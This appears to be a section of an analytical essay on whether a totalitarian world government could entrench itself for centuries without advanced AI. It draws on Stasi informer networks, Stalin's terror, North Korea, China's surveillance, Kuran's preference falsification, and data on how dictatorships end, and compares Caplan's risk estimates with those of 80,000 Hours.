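East Germany's Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, relied less on people volunteering information. By 1988 it had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 informers, according to the BStU, the agency that kept its files after the regime fell. East Germany had about 16 million people, so there was one employee for every 176 people and one informer for every 85. Estimates of informer numbers vary. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) mentions an earlier estimate of 174,000, while *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) uses 142,000 for the 1980s. The network took decades to build. In the region around Frankfurt an der Oder, the Stasi had 533 informers in 1952 and 4,977 in 1985.

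According to Lichter and colleagues, Stasi officers recruited informers by choosing people with useful friends or colleagues and asking for their help. The Stasi generally turned away volunteers and rarely had to force anyone. Some people agreed out of conviction, and others to help their careers. Informers kept their ordinary jobs and met their officer regularly in secret. The Stasi also opened mail, bugged telephones and searched flats while the occupants were out.

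The Stasi preferred to use its information quietly. A student with the wrong opinions might fail to get a university place, or an engineer might never get a promotion. Officers spread partly true rumours to ruin a marriage or make a dissident's friends suspect he was an informer. Relatives often suffered too. These methods produced fewer martyrs than public trials, and the victim might never be sure that the Stasi was responsible.

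The Stasi was still far from stopping every forbidden act. Lichter and colleagues report that about 0.1 percent of the population left each year between 1962 and 1988, and that 6 to 7 percent of these people crossed the border illegally. That is roughly a thousand illegal crossings a year, even though the guards at the wall had orders to shoot. A regime can survive that many escapes, but containing one of Bostrom's Type 1 technologies, with which individuals could easily cause mass destruction, would require policing that almost never failed. Ordinary surveillance may therefore be enough to keep a dictator in power but not enough for the containment that Bostrom's argument requires.

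### Stalin's terror and North Korea's inherited status

Stalin's police could terrorise people without knowing much about them. In July 1937 the Soviet leadership approved an order that set quotas for how many people each region should shoot and how many it should send to camps. The first quotas totalled more than 70,000 shootings and nearly 200,000 camp sentences. Regional officials asked for higher numbers and usually got them. Interrogators beat prisoners until they confessed and named accomplices, so each arrest supplied new suspects. Police records list about 680,000 executions in 1937 and 1938.

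Historians could not study such records properly until the Soviet archives opened. *Victims of the Soviet Penal System in the Pre-War Years* (Getty, Rittersporn and Zemskov, 1993) gave an early account of them. According to Ellman (2002), many readers were surprised to learn from it that 5.4 million people left the Gulag, the system of labour camps, between 1934 and 1952. A large share of them went into the army during the war. Gulag Online's *The scale of Soviet political terror* estimates from arrest reports that political terror had about 5.1 to 5.3 million victims, but the reports count arrests, not people, and the police arrested some people four or five times.

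Terror by quota is a crude way of controlling people. A threat makes people obey only if obeying makes them safer, and a quota also catches people who have done nothing. The terror still made everyone afraid of standing out, or of knowing someone who did. It also killed many of the officers, engineers and officials the state needed.

North Korea's system is more orderly and has lasted much longer. Every household belongs to an *inminban*, a neighbourhood unit of roughly 20 to 40 families. Its leader, usually a middle-aged woman, keeps track of who lives where, who is staying overnight and who seems to have more money than they should. She reports to the police, who also make night-time checks. Most people must attend meetings, usually weekly, where they confess their own faults and criticise somebody else's.

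The North Korean government also gives each family a hereditary status, or *songbun*. In the decades after the Korean War, officials investigated what people's fathers and grandfathers had done under Japanese rule and during the war, and sorted them into a loyal core, a wavering middle and a hostile class. Robert Collins describes the system in *Marked for Life* (2012), a report for the Committee for Human Rights in North Korea. Status affects schooling, jobs, housing and permission to live in the capital. A person who commits a political crime can ruin the prospects of children not yet born, and the police may send close relatives to a prison camp as well. A United Nations inquiry estimated in 2014 that these camps held 80,000 to 120,000 people, or up to about half a percent of the population.

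All of this requires little more than files and regular meetings, but bribery has weakened it. After the famine of the 1990s, many North Koreans began to live by private trade. They could use their earnings to bribe unit leaders and policemen, many of whom were also short of food, to overlook a trip or a foreign film.

### Why partial surveillance can be enough

No regime without AI has watched everyone, but it did not need to if people could not tell who was watching. Deutschlandmuseum's *Exorcizing the Stasi* notes that East Germans could assume that colleagues, acquaintances and even relatives were collecting information about them. A simple calculation shows why this made it hard to organise anything. If a share p of the population are informers, and they are scattered at random, the chance that a group of n people contains at least one is

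1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The Stasi had 189,000 informers among 16 million people, or about 1.2 percent of the population. If informers had been spread at random, the chance of a group including at least one would have been about 6 percent for a group of five, 30 percent for a group of 30, and 70 percent for a group of 100. A few friends could usually speak freely, but a political movement could not. The Stasi concentrated its informers where it expected trouble, so the danger was greater for a church peace group than for a chess club. Historians cited by Lichter and colleagues also say that independent discussion survived only in very small groups.

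People then start to censor themselves. According to The Irish Times, a study of court files from Augsburg found that three-quarters of the cases in 1933 began when somebody overheard anti-Nazi remarks in a pub. By 1939 the figure was 10 percent. People had probably learned to be careful in pubs, although the police may also have become more interested in other offences.

Self-censorship also keeps people from knowing how many others secretly agree with them. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of social or political pressure. When most people do this, a country in which 80 percent of the people hate the government can look, even to them, much like one in which 10 percent do.

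Kuran assumes that each person will protest openly once enough others are doing so. In one of his examples, one person out of ten will protest alone and another will never join. The other eight will join once 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 people, respectively, are already protesting. The first person protests, nobody follows, and the country looks calm. But if one of the two people waiting for two protesters becomes slightly braver and needs only one, that person joins the first. Those two bring in a third, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting and the regime has lost control, even though what people want has barely changed.

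A secret police force can therefore achieve a great deal without changing anyone's mind, by stopping the first few people and keeping everyone else ignorant of how many might follow. Hidden loyalties can last for years. Evans notes that trade unions and workers' parties reappeared across Germany very soon after the Nazi defeat in 1945, although the regime had suppressed them for twelve years.

The same mechanism can make a regime's collapse sudden. In Leipzig, the weekly demonstrations grew from several thousand people in late September 1989 to about 70,000 on 9 October, and to several hundred thousand within weeks. Kuran cites a survey from a few months later in which 76 percent of East Germans said the peaceful revolution had taken them completely by surprise. The Stasi's dense network had kept opponents of the regime from seeing how many they were, but had not reduced their number.

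Kuran's theory is easier to apply after a revolution than before one. Nobody can observe people's thresholds, and a country may be quiet because most people are reasonably content. Historians face the same difficulty in the dispute over Nazi Germany, where they must use the behaviour of frightened people to judge how far those people supported the regime.

### China's surveillance system

The political scientist Minxin Pei argues in *The Sentinel State* (2024) that modern technology has not made informers unnecessary in China. Cheung (2024), introducing an interview with Pei, writes that the true advantage of China's surveillance system is its "human networks of informers and state workers".

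In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024), Pei estimates that ordinary informants make up 0.7 to 1.1 percent of China's population, or 9.8 to 15.4 million people, not counting the more specialised ones the police recruit. Most are unpaid. The two main watch lists cover 7.3 to 12.7 million people, including persistent petitioners, former soldiers and members of banned sects.

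China controls its population with relatively few secret police. At East Germany's ratio of secret police to population, it would need about 8.5 million, but it has only about 2 million uniformed police in total. Pei attributes the difference to what he calls distributed surveillance, in which universities, state companies and neighbourhood committees each watch the people they already deal with. The Communist Party has members inside all these bodies, and its political-legal committees coordinate their work from the capital down to the county. Much of this organisation is older than any camera network. It combines Soviet household registration with *baojia*, an imperial Chinese system in which groups of households were responsible for one another.

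Pei says technology has greatly increased the capacity of China's surveillance system but leaves blind spots, because people can wear masks or leave their phones at home. Somebody still has to knock on the door to check that a person on a watch list is there. Around sensitive dates, such as the annual session of the national legislature, local authorities may assign five people to watch a single target. Pei concludes that other dictatorships that buy Chinese cameras cannot also import the Chinese Communist Party's organisation.

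Other researchers give technology more weight. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), the political scientist Xu Xu argues that a dictator who cannot tell opponents from supporters has to buy off large parts of the public, and that reading people's messages lets him arrest the real opponents and spend less on everyone else. Xu found that Chinese local governments with digital surveillance spent more on security, arrested more activists and provided fewer public services. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues found that local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later protests.

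These findings show that technology makes repression more effective, which Pei accepts, but not that technology could work without the party's human network, because every place studied has one. Even in Xinjiang, where the police use some of China's most intrusive technology, the regional government advertised about 100,000 security jobs in one year, starting in 2016, and sent huge numbers of officials to stay in Muslim families' homes.

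Pei's evidence is also weak on technology. He pieced together his estimates from the yearbooks that Chinese counties publish, which contain some information about informants and watch lists. The technical details are secret, and he says that scholars know little about how the high-tech part works. This makes it easier to show that people matter in such a system than to measure how much machines now do. The order of events is better evidence on whether AI is needed, because the party had kept control of a billion people for decades before it had modern facial recognition.

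### The cost in labour and trust

Continuous surveillance requires a lot of people. A week has 168 hours, so watching one person all the time takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each, close to the teams of five that Pei describes. Assigning a team of five to everyone on China's two watch lists would take between 36 and 64 million people, so the authorities can do it only for a small number of targets or for a few days. Pei thinks the system could be overwhelmed if economic stagnation drove another 1 percent of the population into protest.

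Surveillance also does damage that does not appear in a police budget. Lichter and colleagues measured some of it by comparing neighbouring East German counties on opposite sides of district borders. They compared neighbours because the Stasi may have sent more informers to places that were already poor or distrustful, which would make a simpler comparison misleading. Each Stasi district office decided for itself how to secure its territory, and some recruited informers far more heavily than others. The districts had no power to make laws, and five federal states replaced them at reunification in 1990, so counties on either side of a border could be similar in most ways except for the number of informers.

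The researchers compared such pairs of counties. They also used only the part of each county's informer density that they could predict from the other counties in its district, to exclude anything peculiar to the county itself. They used a long-running survey to follow people for up to twenty years after 1990, classifying them by where they had lived in 1989.

On average, 38 people in every 10,000 were informers of the kind that actively spied. The researchers estimated the effect of a typical difference between counties, which was about 14 more informers per 10,000 people:

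| Outcome after reunification | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | 0.1 standard deviations lower |
| Intention to vote | 4.5 percentage points lower |
| Monthly income | €84 lower |
| Share of time unemployed | 1.4 percentage points higher |
| Probability of becoming self-employed | 1.6 percentage points lower |

The effect on trust is fairly small, but the survey measured it in 2003 and 2008, long after the Stasi had gone. The researchers checked their method by testing whether the number of informers in the 1980s was related to voter turnout, unemployment and similar measures from the 1920s and 1930s, and found no relationship within the pairs of counties. Unknown differences between districts could still have affected the results. The study also compares heavy surveillance with somewhat lighter surveillance, so it cannot measure how much the whole system harmed the country.

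These results both harm and help a ruler. A poorer population pays less tax and builds fewer weapons, which is a serious disadvantage if the country has rivals. But people who distrust strangers and take little part in politics are also less likely to organise a revolt. A regime that already ruled the world might accept a poorer population in return for a lower risk of revolt.

### The Stasi's ratio applied to the world

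With eight billion people, the world has 500 times the population of East Germany. A worldwide Stasi with the same ratios would need

91,015 × 500 ≈ 45.5 million full-time employees

189,000 × 500 = 94.5 million informers,

or 140 million people altogether. The true requirement might be lower, since the Stasi's staff included bodyguards and foreign spies. Other regimes used very different numbers:

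| Model | Full-time secret police for the world | Informers for the world |
|---|---|---|
| Stasi, 1988 | 45.5 million | 94.5 million |
| Gestapo in Saxony, 1936–37 | 760,000 | No reliable figure |
| Gestapo in Prussia, 1935 | 320,000 | No reliable figure |
| China, from Pei's estimate | No reliable figure | 56–88 million |

The Gestapo figures look so small partly because the courts, the ordinary police and the public did much of the work.

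Even a worldwide force staffed at the Stasi's ratio would be possible. Its 45.5 million employees would be a little over 1 percent of the world's workers, though considerably more than all the soldiers now on active duty. If each cost $20,000 a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, the total would be $910 billion, or about $114 for every person on earth. That is slightly less than the $140 Bostrom suggested for his High-tech Panopticon, and about a third of what governments already spend on their armed forces. Most of the informers would cost very little.

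Size alone would not make such an organisation unmanageable either. If each manager supervised ten people, an organisation 500 times larger would need only about three more layers of management, because three layers allow for 1,000 times as many people (10 × 10 × 10).

The party would be harder to reproduce. East Germany's ruling party had about 2.3 million members, or one person in seven, and they helped run almost every workplace and school. The same share of the world's population would be more than 1.1 billion people. China's party includes a smaller share of the population, around 7 percent, but even that would mean about 570 million members worldwide. They would have to work in thousands of languages, and many would come from countries whose people regarded the new rulers as foreign. Soviet occupiers and German communists built East Germany's party, but a world regime would have to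 build one almost everywhere, and the country-by-country figures don't show how it would do so.

The calculation therefore gives the fourth premise limited support. The world has enough people and money for Stasi-style control without AI, but this does not mean that those people would work together under one ruler, tell him the truth and obey him.

### The dictator's dilemma

The fear that silences opponents also makes it hard for a ruler to learn what people think. In *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998), the economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma. People who are afraid of a ruler praise him whether or not they support him. The more power he has over them, the less he can learn from their praise, and he becomes unsure whom to trust. Wintrobe thought that dictators respond by repressing people and also buying their loyalty with jobs, privileges and money, often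 paying too much because they cannot tell how much would be enough.

Totalitarian governments struggled to get accurate facts as well as honest opinions. The Soviet census of January 1937 found about 162 million people, several million fewer than Stalin's own statements had implied, partly because of the famine his policies had caused. The government suppressed the results, arrested the officials in charge and shot several of them. The statisticians who ran the next census, in 1939, therefore had a reason to report a higher number. In China in 1958, local officials competed to exaggerate their harvests, and the government announced a grain crop of 375 million tonnes when the real figure was about 200 million. The state took its share of the grain based on the false reports, which contributed to a famine that killed tens of millions.

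A state can use secret informers to learn what people might tell a friend but would never tell an official. But informers' reports pass through superiors who have careers to protect. In August 1989 Erich Mielke, the minister in charge of the Stasi, asked his regional commanders whether an uprising like that of June 1953 was about to break out. One assured him that it was not, because the Stasi was there to prevent it. The Berlin Wall opened ten weeks later. A worldwide Stasi would have more layers of management, which would give officials more opportunities to soften bad news.

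In *Dictatorship and Information* (2023), the political scientist Martin Dimitrov argues that communist governments learned a great deal from party reports, secret informers and the millions of complaints that citizens sent in about housing and shortages. The Stasi's reports to the East German leadership were often quite frank about public discontent. East Germany's leaders had much of the information they needed, and failed because they would not or could not act on it.

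### Cooperators who may refuse

A ruler also has to rely on the people who carry out his orders. The sixteenth-century French writer Étienne de La Boétie observed that a tyrant has only the eyes and hands his subjects lend him. The Stasi had 91,015 employees, and any of them could have worked slowly, warned a friend or lost a file.

One person's refusal rarely stops a crackdown. In May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian of the Chinese army refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army replaced him, a military court sent him to prison, and other units shot their way to Tiananmen Square.

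On 9 October 1989, 70,000 people demonstrated in Leipzig. The East German authorities had assembled thousands of police, soldiers and militiamen, though some of the militiamen did not turn up, and hospitals had prepared for casualties. Faced with so large a crowd and no clear order from Berlin, local commanders held their forces back. In Romania that December, troops first fired on protesters, but the army then changed sides, and Nicolae Ceaușescu's government fell within hours.

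Kuran's reasoning applies to soldiers and police as well as to protesters. An officer who would refuse to shoot if his colleagues also refused may shoot because he thinks he is alone. If a few refuse openly, others may discover that they are not alone. A ruler therefore tries to keep his cooperators uncertain about one another. He can create several security forces that spy on each other, bring in troops from distant provinces with little sympathy for the local people, or involve officers in crimes for which a new government would punish them. These methods often work for decades, but they all need further cooperators. Stalin had two successive heads of his secret police shot, Genrikh Yagoda in 1938 and Nikolai Yezhov in 1940, and each time he had to appoint someone else.

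## Why totalitarian regimes ended and what could make one last

Stalin was still in control of the police, the army and the party when he died of a stroke in March 1953, and within weeks his successors began to dismantle his terror. Hitler's regime ended in military defeat, and East Germany's collapsed once its own officials would no longer defend it. The argument's fifth premise is that a regime could avoid all of these endings for centuries with only people and ordinary technology.

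### Defeat in war

Caplan argues in his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) that only a crushing defeat could have removed the Nazis. He says nobody pushed Hitler into the war that destroyed him, since he faced no serious opposition at home and his generals wanted a less aggressive foreign policy. This slightly overstates Hitler's security, because German officers plotted against him in 1938 and nearly killed him with a bomb in July 1944. But they acted because they feared a disastrous war or were already losing one, so a more cautious Hitler might well have ruled until he died of natural causes.

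The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for less than four years and killed about a quarter of its people. They also raided villages across the border in Vietnam. Vietnam invaded in December 1978 and took the capital within two weeks. Several of the Cambodians it put in charge were former Khmer Rouge officers who had fled the regime's purges.

Both regimes might have lasted longer if they had left their neighbours alone. But totalitarian rulers may find such blunders hard to avoid, because one person can decide on a war and officials are afraid to bring him bad news. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Germany was about to invade, and Hitler declared war on the United States when he did not have to.

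### The death of the leader

In the month Stalin died, his successors announced an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners. By the end of the year they had shot Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's former secret police chief. Nikita Khrushchev, who won the struggle for power, released most of the remaining political prisoners and denounced Stalin's crimes in 1956. Caplan thinks the denunciation demoralised communists everywhere, because the party now agreed with its Western critics that Stalin had been a tyrant.

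Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964 and stopped public discussion of Stalin's crimes, but they did not bring back mass killing. As they aged, it became harder to find a reliable veteran of the Stalin years to lead the country. In 1985 they chose Mikhail Gorbachev, who was 54. His moderate reforms got out of control, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

China changed faster. Mao died in September 1976, and within a month his successors had arrested his widow and her closest allies. By the end of 1978 Deng Xiaoping, whom Mao had twice purged, was the most powerful man in the country. He let farmers work for themselves and made Maoist ideology much less important in daily life. The party kept its dictatorship but stopped trying to remake everybody.

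Caplan concludes that the new communist leaders could have continued the old system but were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth for it. He points out that communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and that the reforms came when conditions were comparatively good.

The new leaders also had a more personal motive for limiting terror. Stalin's colleagues had spent years afraid that he would have them shot, and they did not want another ruler who could do so. When Khrushchev lost power, he received a pension. In China, the Cultural Revolution had ruined Deng's own family, and one of his sons never walked again after falling from a window while Red Guards were holding him. Officials would have this motive even if their regime ruled the whole world.

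### Resistance and loss of belief

Popular resistance has rarely defeated a totalitarian regime whose leaders were still willing to kill. Soviet tanks crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956, but in 1989 Gorbachev would not send tanks to save the communist governments of Eastern Europe. In August 1991 Soviet hard-liners detained him and moved troops into Moscow. They gave up after three days, partly because some commanders were unwilling to storm the Russian parliament. The crowds of 1989 and 1991 mattered a great deal, but they faced rulers who had lost much of their confidence.

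North Korea's rulers have avoided this so far. The state is 78 years old, older than the Soviet Union was when it collapsed, and power has passed from father to son twice. Kim Il Sung began preparing his son to succeed him about two decades before he died in 1994. Kim Jong Un, the grandson, took over in 2011 and had his powerful uncle executed two years later. Inheritance gives officials an obvious person to rally around and leaves little room for rivals, but every heir has to be capable of ruling and willing to continue the system.

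### How other dictators lose power

There have been too few totalitarian regimes for useful statistics. Caplan treats the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as basically one data point, because each government's fall helped bring down the next. Political scientists have much more data on dictatorships in general, most of which were not totalitarian.

Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), examined dictators who lost power between 1946 and 2008 by means their constitutions did not provide for. He could establish what had happened to 303 of them:

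| How the ruler lost power | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

These figures leave out natural deaths, elections, votes by ruling bodies and hereditary successions. *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* cites research by Frantz and Stein in which coups account for about a third of all exits from power in autocracies, which is still more than any other cause.

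Svolik argues that coups are common because no independent authority can make a dictator keep his promises. His allies can protect themselves only by threatening to remove him. But they can't be sure that a rebellion would succeed, so he may be able to gain power little by little until they can no longer stop him. Svolik calls such a ruler an established autocrat. These rulers are rare and tend to last a long time. A stroke killed Stalin, an American-led invasion removed Saddam Hussein, and an uprising ended Muammar Qaddafi's rule in Libya. A totalitarian leader who has purged his rivals is therefore in much less danger from insiders than one would expect from the table, and his own death becomes the greater problem.

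A regime can outlive its leader. *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) defines a regime by its rules about who may lead and whose interests count. By this definition, Iran's last two shahs, father and son, belonged to one regime, and the clerics who took power in 1979 formed another. The data cover 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, which ruled for a combined 4,587 years, or about 16 years each. The true average lifespan is longer, since some of the regimes began before 1946 or were still in power in 2010.

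About 45 percent of leadership changes also ended the regime, but more than half of those regimes gave way to another autocracy, so fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy. The 45 percent figure overstates how much an orderly succession endangers a regime, because it includes cases where a revolution removed the leader and the regime together. In *When Dictators Die* (2016), Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz looked only at dictators who died in office and found that the regime survived in 92 percent of cases.

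Even 92 percent is not high enough for a regime that has to last a very long time. If each leader rules for 25 years, a regime faces about 12 successions in three centuries and 40 in a thousand years. Treating each succession as an independent risk gives:

| Chance of surviving each succession | Chance of surviving 12 | Chance of surviving 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.08% | Almost zero |
| 92% | 37% | 4% |
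| 98% | 78% | 45% |

For totalitarian rule to last, a regime has to stay totalitarian as well as keep power. The communist parties of the Soviet Union and China kept power after Stalin and Mao died, so they would count as successes if only keeping power mattered, even though their totalitarian rule had ended or was ending.

### Caplan's dilemma

Caplan thinks new leaders moderated these regimes mainly because freer and richer countries existed alongside them. Totalitarian governments limited contact with foreigners, but senior officials were especially likely to travel and see the difference. Many of them lost faith in their own system, and the next leader had to be a senior official.

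Openness to the rest of the world weakens the loyalty of a totalitarian regime's future leaders. A regime could reduce this danger by cutting itself off, as Albania and North Korea did. But it would then be unable to borrow ideas from abroad, and totalitarian regimes are already bad at developing their own. Eventually its rivals would be strong enough to remove it at little risk to themselves.

Soviet history has two good examples of the first danger. Alexander Yakovlev spent ten years as ambassador to Canada before becoming one of the chief architects of Gorbachev's reforms. In 1989 Boris Yeltsin, soon to be Russia's president, was astonished by the choice of food in an ordinary Texas supermarket. But contact with richer countries doesn't always have this effect. Pol Pot, who led the Khmer Rouge, became a communist while studying in Paris. Kim Jong Un went to school in Switzerland. Bashar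 al-Assad trained as an eye doctor in London before inheriting Syria's dictatorship, which he then defended through years of civil war.

North Korea also complicates the second half of the dilemma. South Korea's central bank estimates that the South's economy is about 60 times the size of the North's, so the North has fallen behind, as Caplan would predict. But it now has nuclear weapons, which make it extremely dangerous to attack. A poor and isolated regime may now survive much longer than it could when military strength depended mainly on industry.

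A totalitarian world government would not face the dilemma. Its officials would have no better country to visit, and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Caplan thinks stagnation might make it more stable, because a rule against all change is easier to follow than a rule against only the changes that threaten the regime.

A few totalitarian states that divided the world between them, as in George Orwell's novel *1984*, could have a similar effect. Officials who travelled would see only the same poverty and fear, and each government could use the others as enemies to keep up enthusiasm at home. Caplan considers this less stable than a single state, because a province might break away, become freer and make the rest of the world look bad.

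Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect against a totalitarian one better than today's separate states do. Caplan replied that any world government would begin democratically, but if it later became totalitarian, no free countries would be left as a safety valve.

### Technologies that could keep a regime totalitarian

According to Caplan, the Politburo could have prevented the Soviet collapse by considering only hard-liners for the leadership, and Mao could have killed everyone he suspected of wanting reform. But a ruler can only do this if he knows who the reformers are, and ambitious officials hide their doubts. Gorbachev's most important patron, for example, was Yuri Andropov, who had run the secret police for 15 years.

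Most of the technologies that worry Caplan would either find such doubters, prevent them from being born, or make it unnecessary to replace the leader:

| Technology | How it might help | Does it need AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Life extension | The leader does not die of old age | No, though AI might speed up the research |
| Psychiatric drugs | People become docile but can still work | No |
| Genetic testing | The party rejects people likely to think critically | Not in principle, since ordinary statistics can link genes to personality |
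| Selective abortion or genetic engineering | The state breeds a loyal population | No, though AI might make it more precise |
| Brain scans | The party finds secret sceptics | Probably narrow AI, to interpret the scans |

Caplan leaves better surveillance out of this group. He thinks devices like Orwell's telescreen, a television that also watches the viewer, would help the police find dissidents but would not make totalitarian rule last much longer. After Stalin, the Soviet government kept the country in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, and it lost power because its own leaders' beliefs changed.

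Life extension would solve the succession problem most directly, and rulers have long wanted it. 80,000 Hours repeats examples from William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Chinese emperors took immortality elixirs that probably contained poisons such as lead. Kim Il Sung funded longevity research and received blood transfusions from young North Koreans. Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan spent millions of dollars of public money on the search, which reportedly produced only a yogurt drink.

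Even a treatment that stopped ageing would not protect a ruler from coups, accidents or assassins. If these gave him a 1 percent chance of losing power each year, he would have a 37 percent chance of lasting a century but only about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand years. He would need to cut the annual risk to 0.1 percent to have a 37 percent chance of lasting a thousand years.

Genetic selection would be slow. Officials tend to reach the top in their fifties or sixties, so a regime that began selecting embryos today would have to survive for about half a century before the first selected children could run it. Until then, it would be run by the unselected people it was worried about. Genes also only partly influence political attitudes, so some sceptics would still get through. Drugs that made senior officials obedient might also reduce the initiative and judgement that a government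 needs from them.

These technologies could also make a totalitarian regime less violent. A government with a docile population could achieve its aims without mass killing, as in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Caplan accepts that technology can also work against dictators, as when photocopiers and fax machines helped people in the Soviet bloc organise and learn about the outside world.

### Two estimates of the risk

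Caplan gave a 5 percent probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more. In an earlier, 2022 version of its article, 80,000 Hours called this outcome "perpetual" totalitarianism and thought the risk was much lower. But Caplan's estimate also includes regimes that last a thousand years and then end.

He also estimated how the probability would change under several conditions:

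| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Cheap and accurate genetic screening for personality, with parents free to decide | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| No fall in the number of independent countries for a thousand years | 0.1% |
| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |

In Caplan's estimates, the risk varies by a factor of about three depending on who controls genetic screening, and by a factor of 250 depending on the number of countries. The existence of rival states therefore matters far more in his estimates than this technology. His figures also imply no more than a 20 percent chance that a single world state emerges in that time, because at 20 percent, the 25 percent risk under such a state would account for his entire 5 percent overall estimate. Taagepera and Nemčok's view that a world state is highly unlikely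 much before the year 3000 would suggest a lower chance.

Caplan calls these numbers guesswork and gives them mainly to make disagreements clearer. The 5 percent covers every possible future, including those with advanced AI, so the numbers don't measure how dangerous a world without AI would be.

80,000 Hours estimates the risk over roughly the next century by multiplying three probabilities:

1. There is a 25 percent chance that future technologies, particularly AI, make it technically possible for a regime to entrench itself.
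2. If so, there is a 25 percent chance that a leader or group tries to use them for this.
3. If someone tries, there is a 5 percent chance of gaining a decisive advantage over all rivals and succeeding.

The result is

0.25 × 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0031,

or about 0.3 percent. The last step is low partly because 80,000 Hours expects the rest of the world to resist. It also says that any of the numbers could be wrong, and the effect is easy to see. If the last step were 1 percent, the total would be about 0.06 percent.

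AI could satisfy the first step of the calculation, but so could life extension or another technology. The second step is that someone uses that technology. The third requires AI only if the decisive advantage comes from better AI, since a group that captured a world government would have no rivals to defeat. The calculation leaves out regimes that entrench themselves without new technology, so it includes no risk from the 75 percent of cases where the first step fails. If the risk in those cases were 0.1 percent, the total would rise by 0.075 percentage points, to about 0.39 percent.

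The two estimates are closer than they look, because a risk of 0.31 percent per century would add up to about 3 percent over a thousand years, compared with Caplan's 5 percent. But Caplan's estimate covers only a world government that lasts at least a thousand years, while 80,000 Hours includes regimes that dominate only part of the world and generally means ones that last millennia or forever.

### Could a world regime last without AI?

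A totalitarian movement that captured a world government without advanced AI would no longer face Caplan's dilemma, and economic failure might not threaten it much either. Stalin and Mao both stayed in power through famines that killed millions, and a world regime would have no competitors to exploit its weakness. A severe enough crop failure or epidemic could still leave it unable to pay and feed its soldiers, and it would be slow to notice the danger if officials were afraid to report bad news.

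Struggles within the regime would be a greater threat. Only 16 of the 303 dictators in Svolik's data lost power through foreign intervention. The other causes could all arise under a world government, though perhaps less often, because there would be no foreign powers to shelter exiles and encourage plotters. Between 235 and 284 the Roman Empire had more than twenty emperors, and most of them were killed by their own soldiers or Roman rivals. A coup might not make the regime milder, since the winner might be just as committed to the ideology. But in each struggle someone would have a reason to seek allies by promising less terror.

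Large states also tend to break apart. For part of that period, rulers in Gaul and Syria ran breakaway empires. A world government would need commanders and administrators on every continent, and any commander strong enough to suppress a rebellion might be strong enough to lead one. Taagepera found that large states typically stayed above half their peak size for 130 years. If the risk of falling below half were constant, a state would have about a 20 percent chance of staying above it for 300 years and a 0.5 percent chance of doing so for a thousand. Those states had foreign enemies, so a world state might do better. But even one successful secession could recreate the outside world the regime had eliminated.

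A world regime's ideology could also change while its institutions survived. Caplan observes that the founders of totalitarian movements usually believe in them sincerely, but over time the leaders care less about remaking human nature and more about keeping control. This shift would tend to turn a totalitarian regime into an ordinary dictatorship, even if there were no richer country to compare it with.

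The Catholic Church is probably the best evidence that an organisation can manage succession for centuries without AI. Cardinals have elected popes since 1059, and popes appoint the cardinals, so each generation of leaders selects the people who will choose the next. Yet the Church's teaching still changed, and in 1965 it endorsed a right to religious freedom that several nineteenth-century popes had condemned. The Church had also lost half of western Christendom to the Reformation.

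A reader commenting on Caplan's Econlib post (2005) cited ancient Egypt as a state that lasted for thousands of years with little outside pressure to change. Egyptian kingship lasted about three thousand years, through some thirty dynasties and several collapses of central rule, because new kings kept restoring it. No single regime survived for the whole period, and the pharaohs had no means of controlling what every villager did and thought.

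In a totalitarian world, too, one regime might fall and another take its place, as happened after more than half of the autocratic breakdowns that Geddes and colleagues recorded. Their preliminary evidence also suggests that democracy is less likely to follow when the fallen dictator had wide personal power or the regime ended in violence. People might then live under totalitarian rule for many centuries even if no single regime lasted that long.

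A world regime without AI might plausibly survive for a century or two, especially if its founders chose their successors as carefully as the Kims did. It is much less plausible that it would last a thousand years, because it would have to manage succession far better than ordinary dictatorships do and keep its ideology nearly fixed for about forty generations.

### Can any regime be permanent?

An evolutionary psychologist argues in *Could a 'permanent global totalitarian state' ever be permanent?* that biology makes perpetual totalitarianism implausible. As long as people reproduce, genes that help them do well under the regime will spread, including any that help them resist or outwit it. The rulers will change too, even if a dictator keeps power in his family, because children inherit a random half of each parent's genes and exceptional parents tend to have less exceptional children.

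Natural selection works slowly, so this argument applies to very long periods. The author asks how oppression could plausibly last for more than a hundred generations, or about 2,500 years. A regime could last the thousand years that Caplan requires before evolution made much difference.

One commenter on the post suggested that a regime could stay ahead of evolution by engineering people to be docile, by sterilising everyone and deciding who may have children, or by keeping one ruler alive indefinitely. None of these necessarily requires AI, but all of them require biology far beyond what exists today. The commenter also pointed out that animals' bodies have kept their cells under control for hundreds of millions of years, despite the occasional cancer. But the cells in a body gain from cooperating because their genes are almost identical, whereas a regime's subjects have many conflicting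 interests.

The author replied that some of these schemes would be pointless for the rulers. A government with the technology to breed obedient servants could probably automate their work instead, and would then have little reason to keep the servants. This is a reason to doubt that the oppression would be permanent, but not a comforting one, because the rulers might let those people die out.

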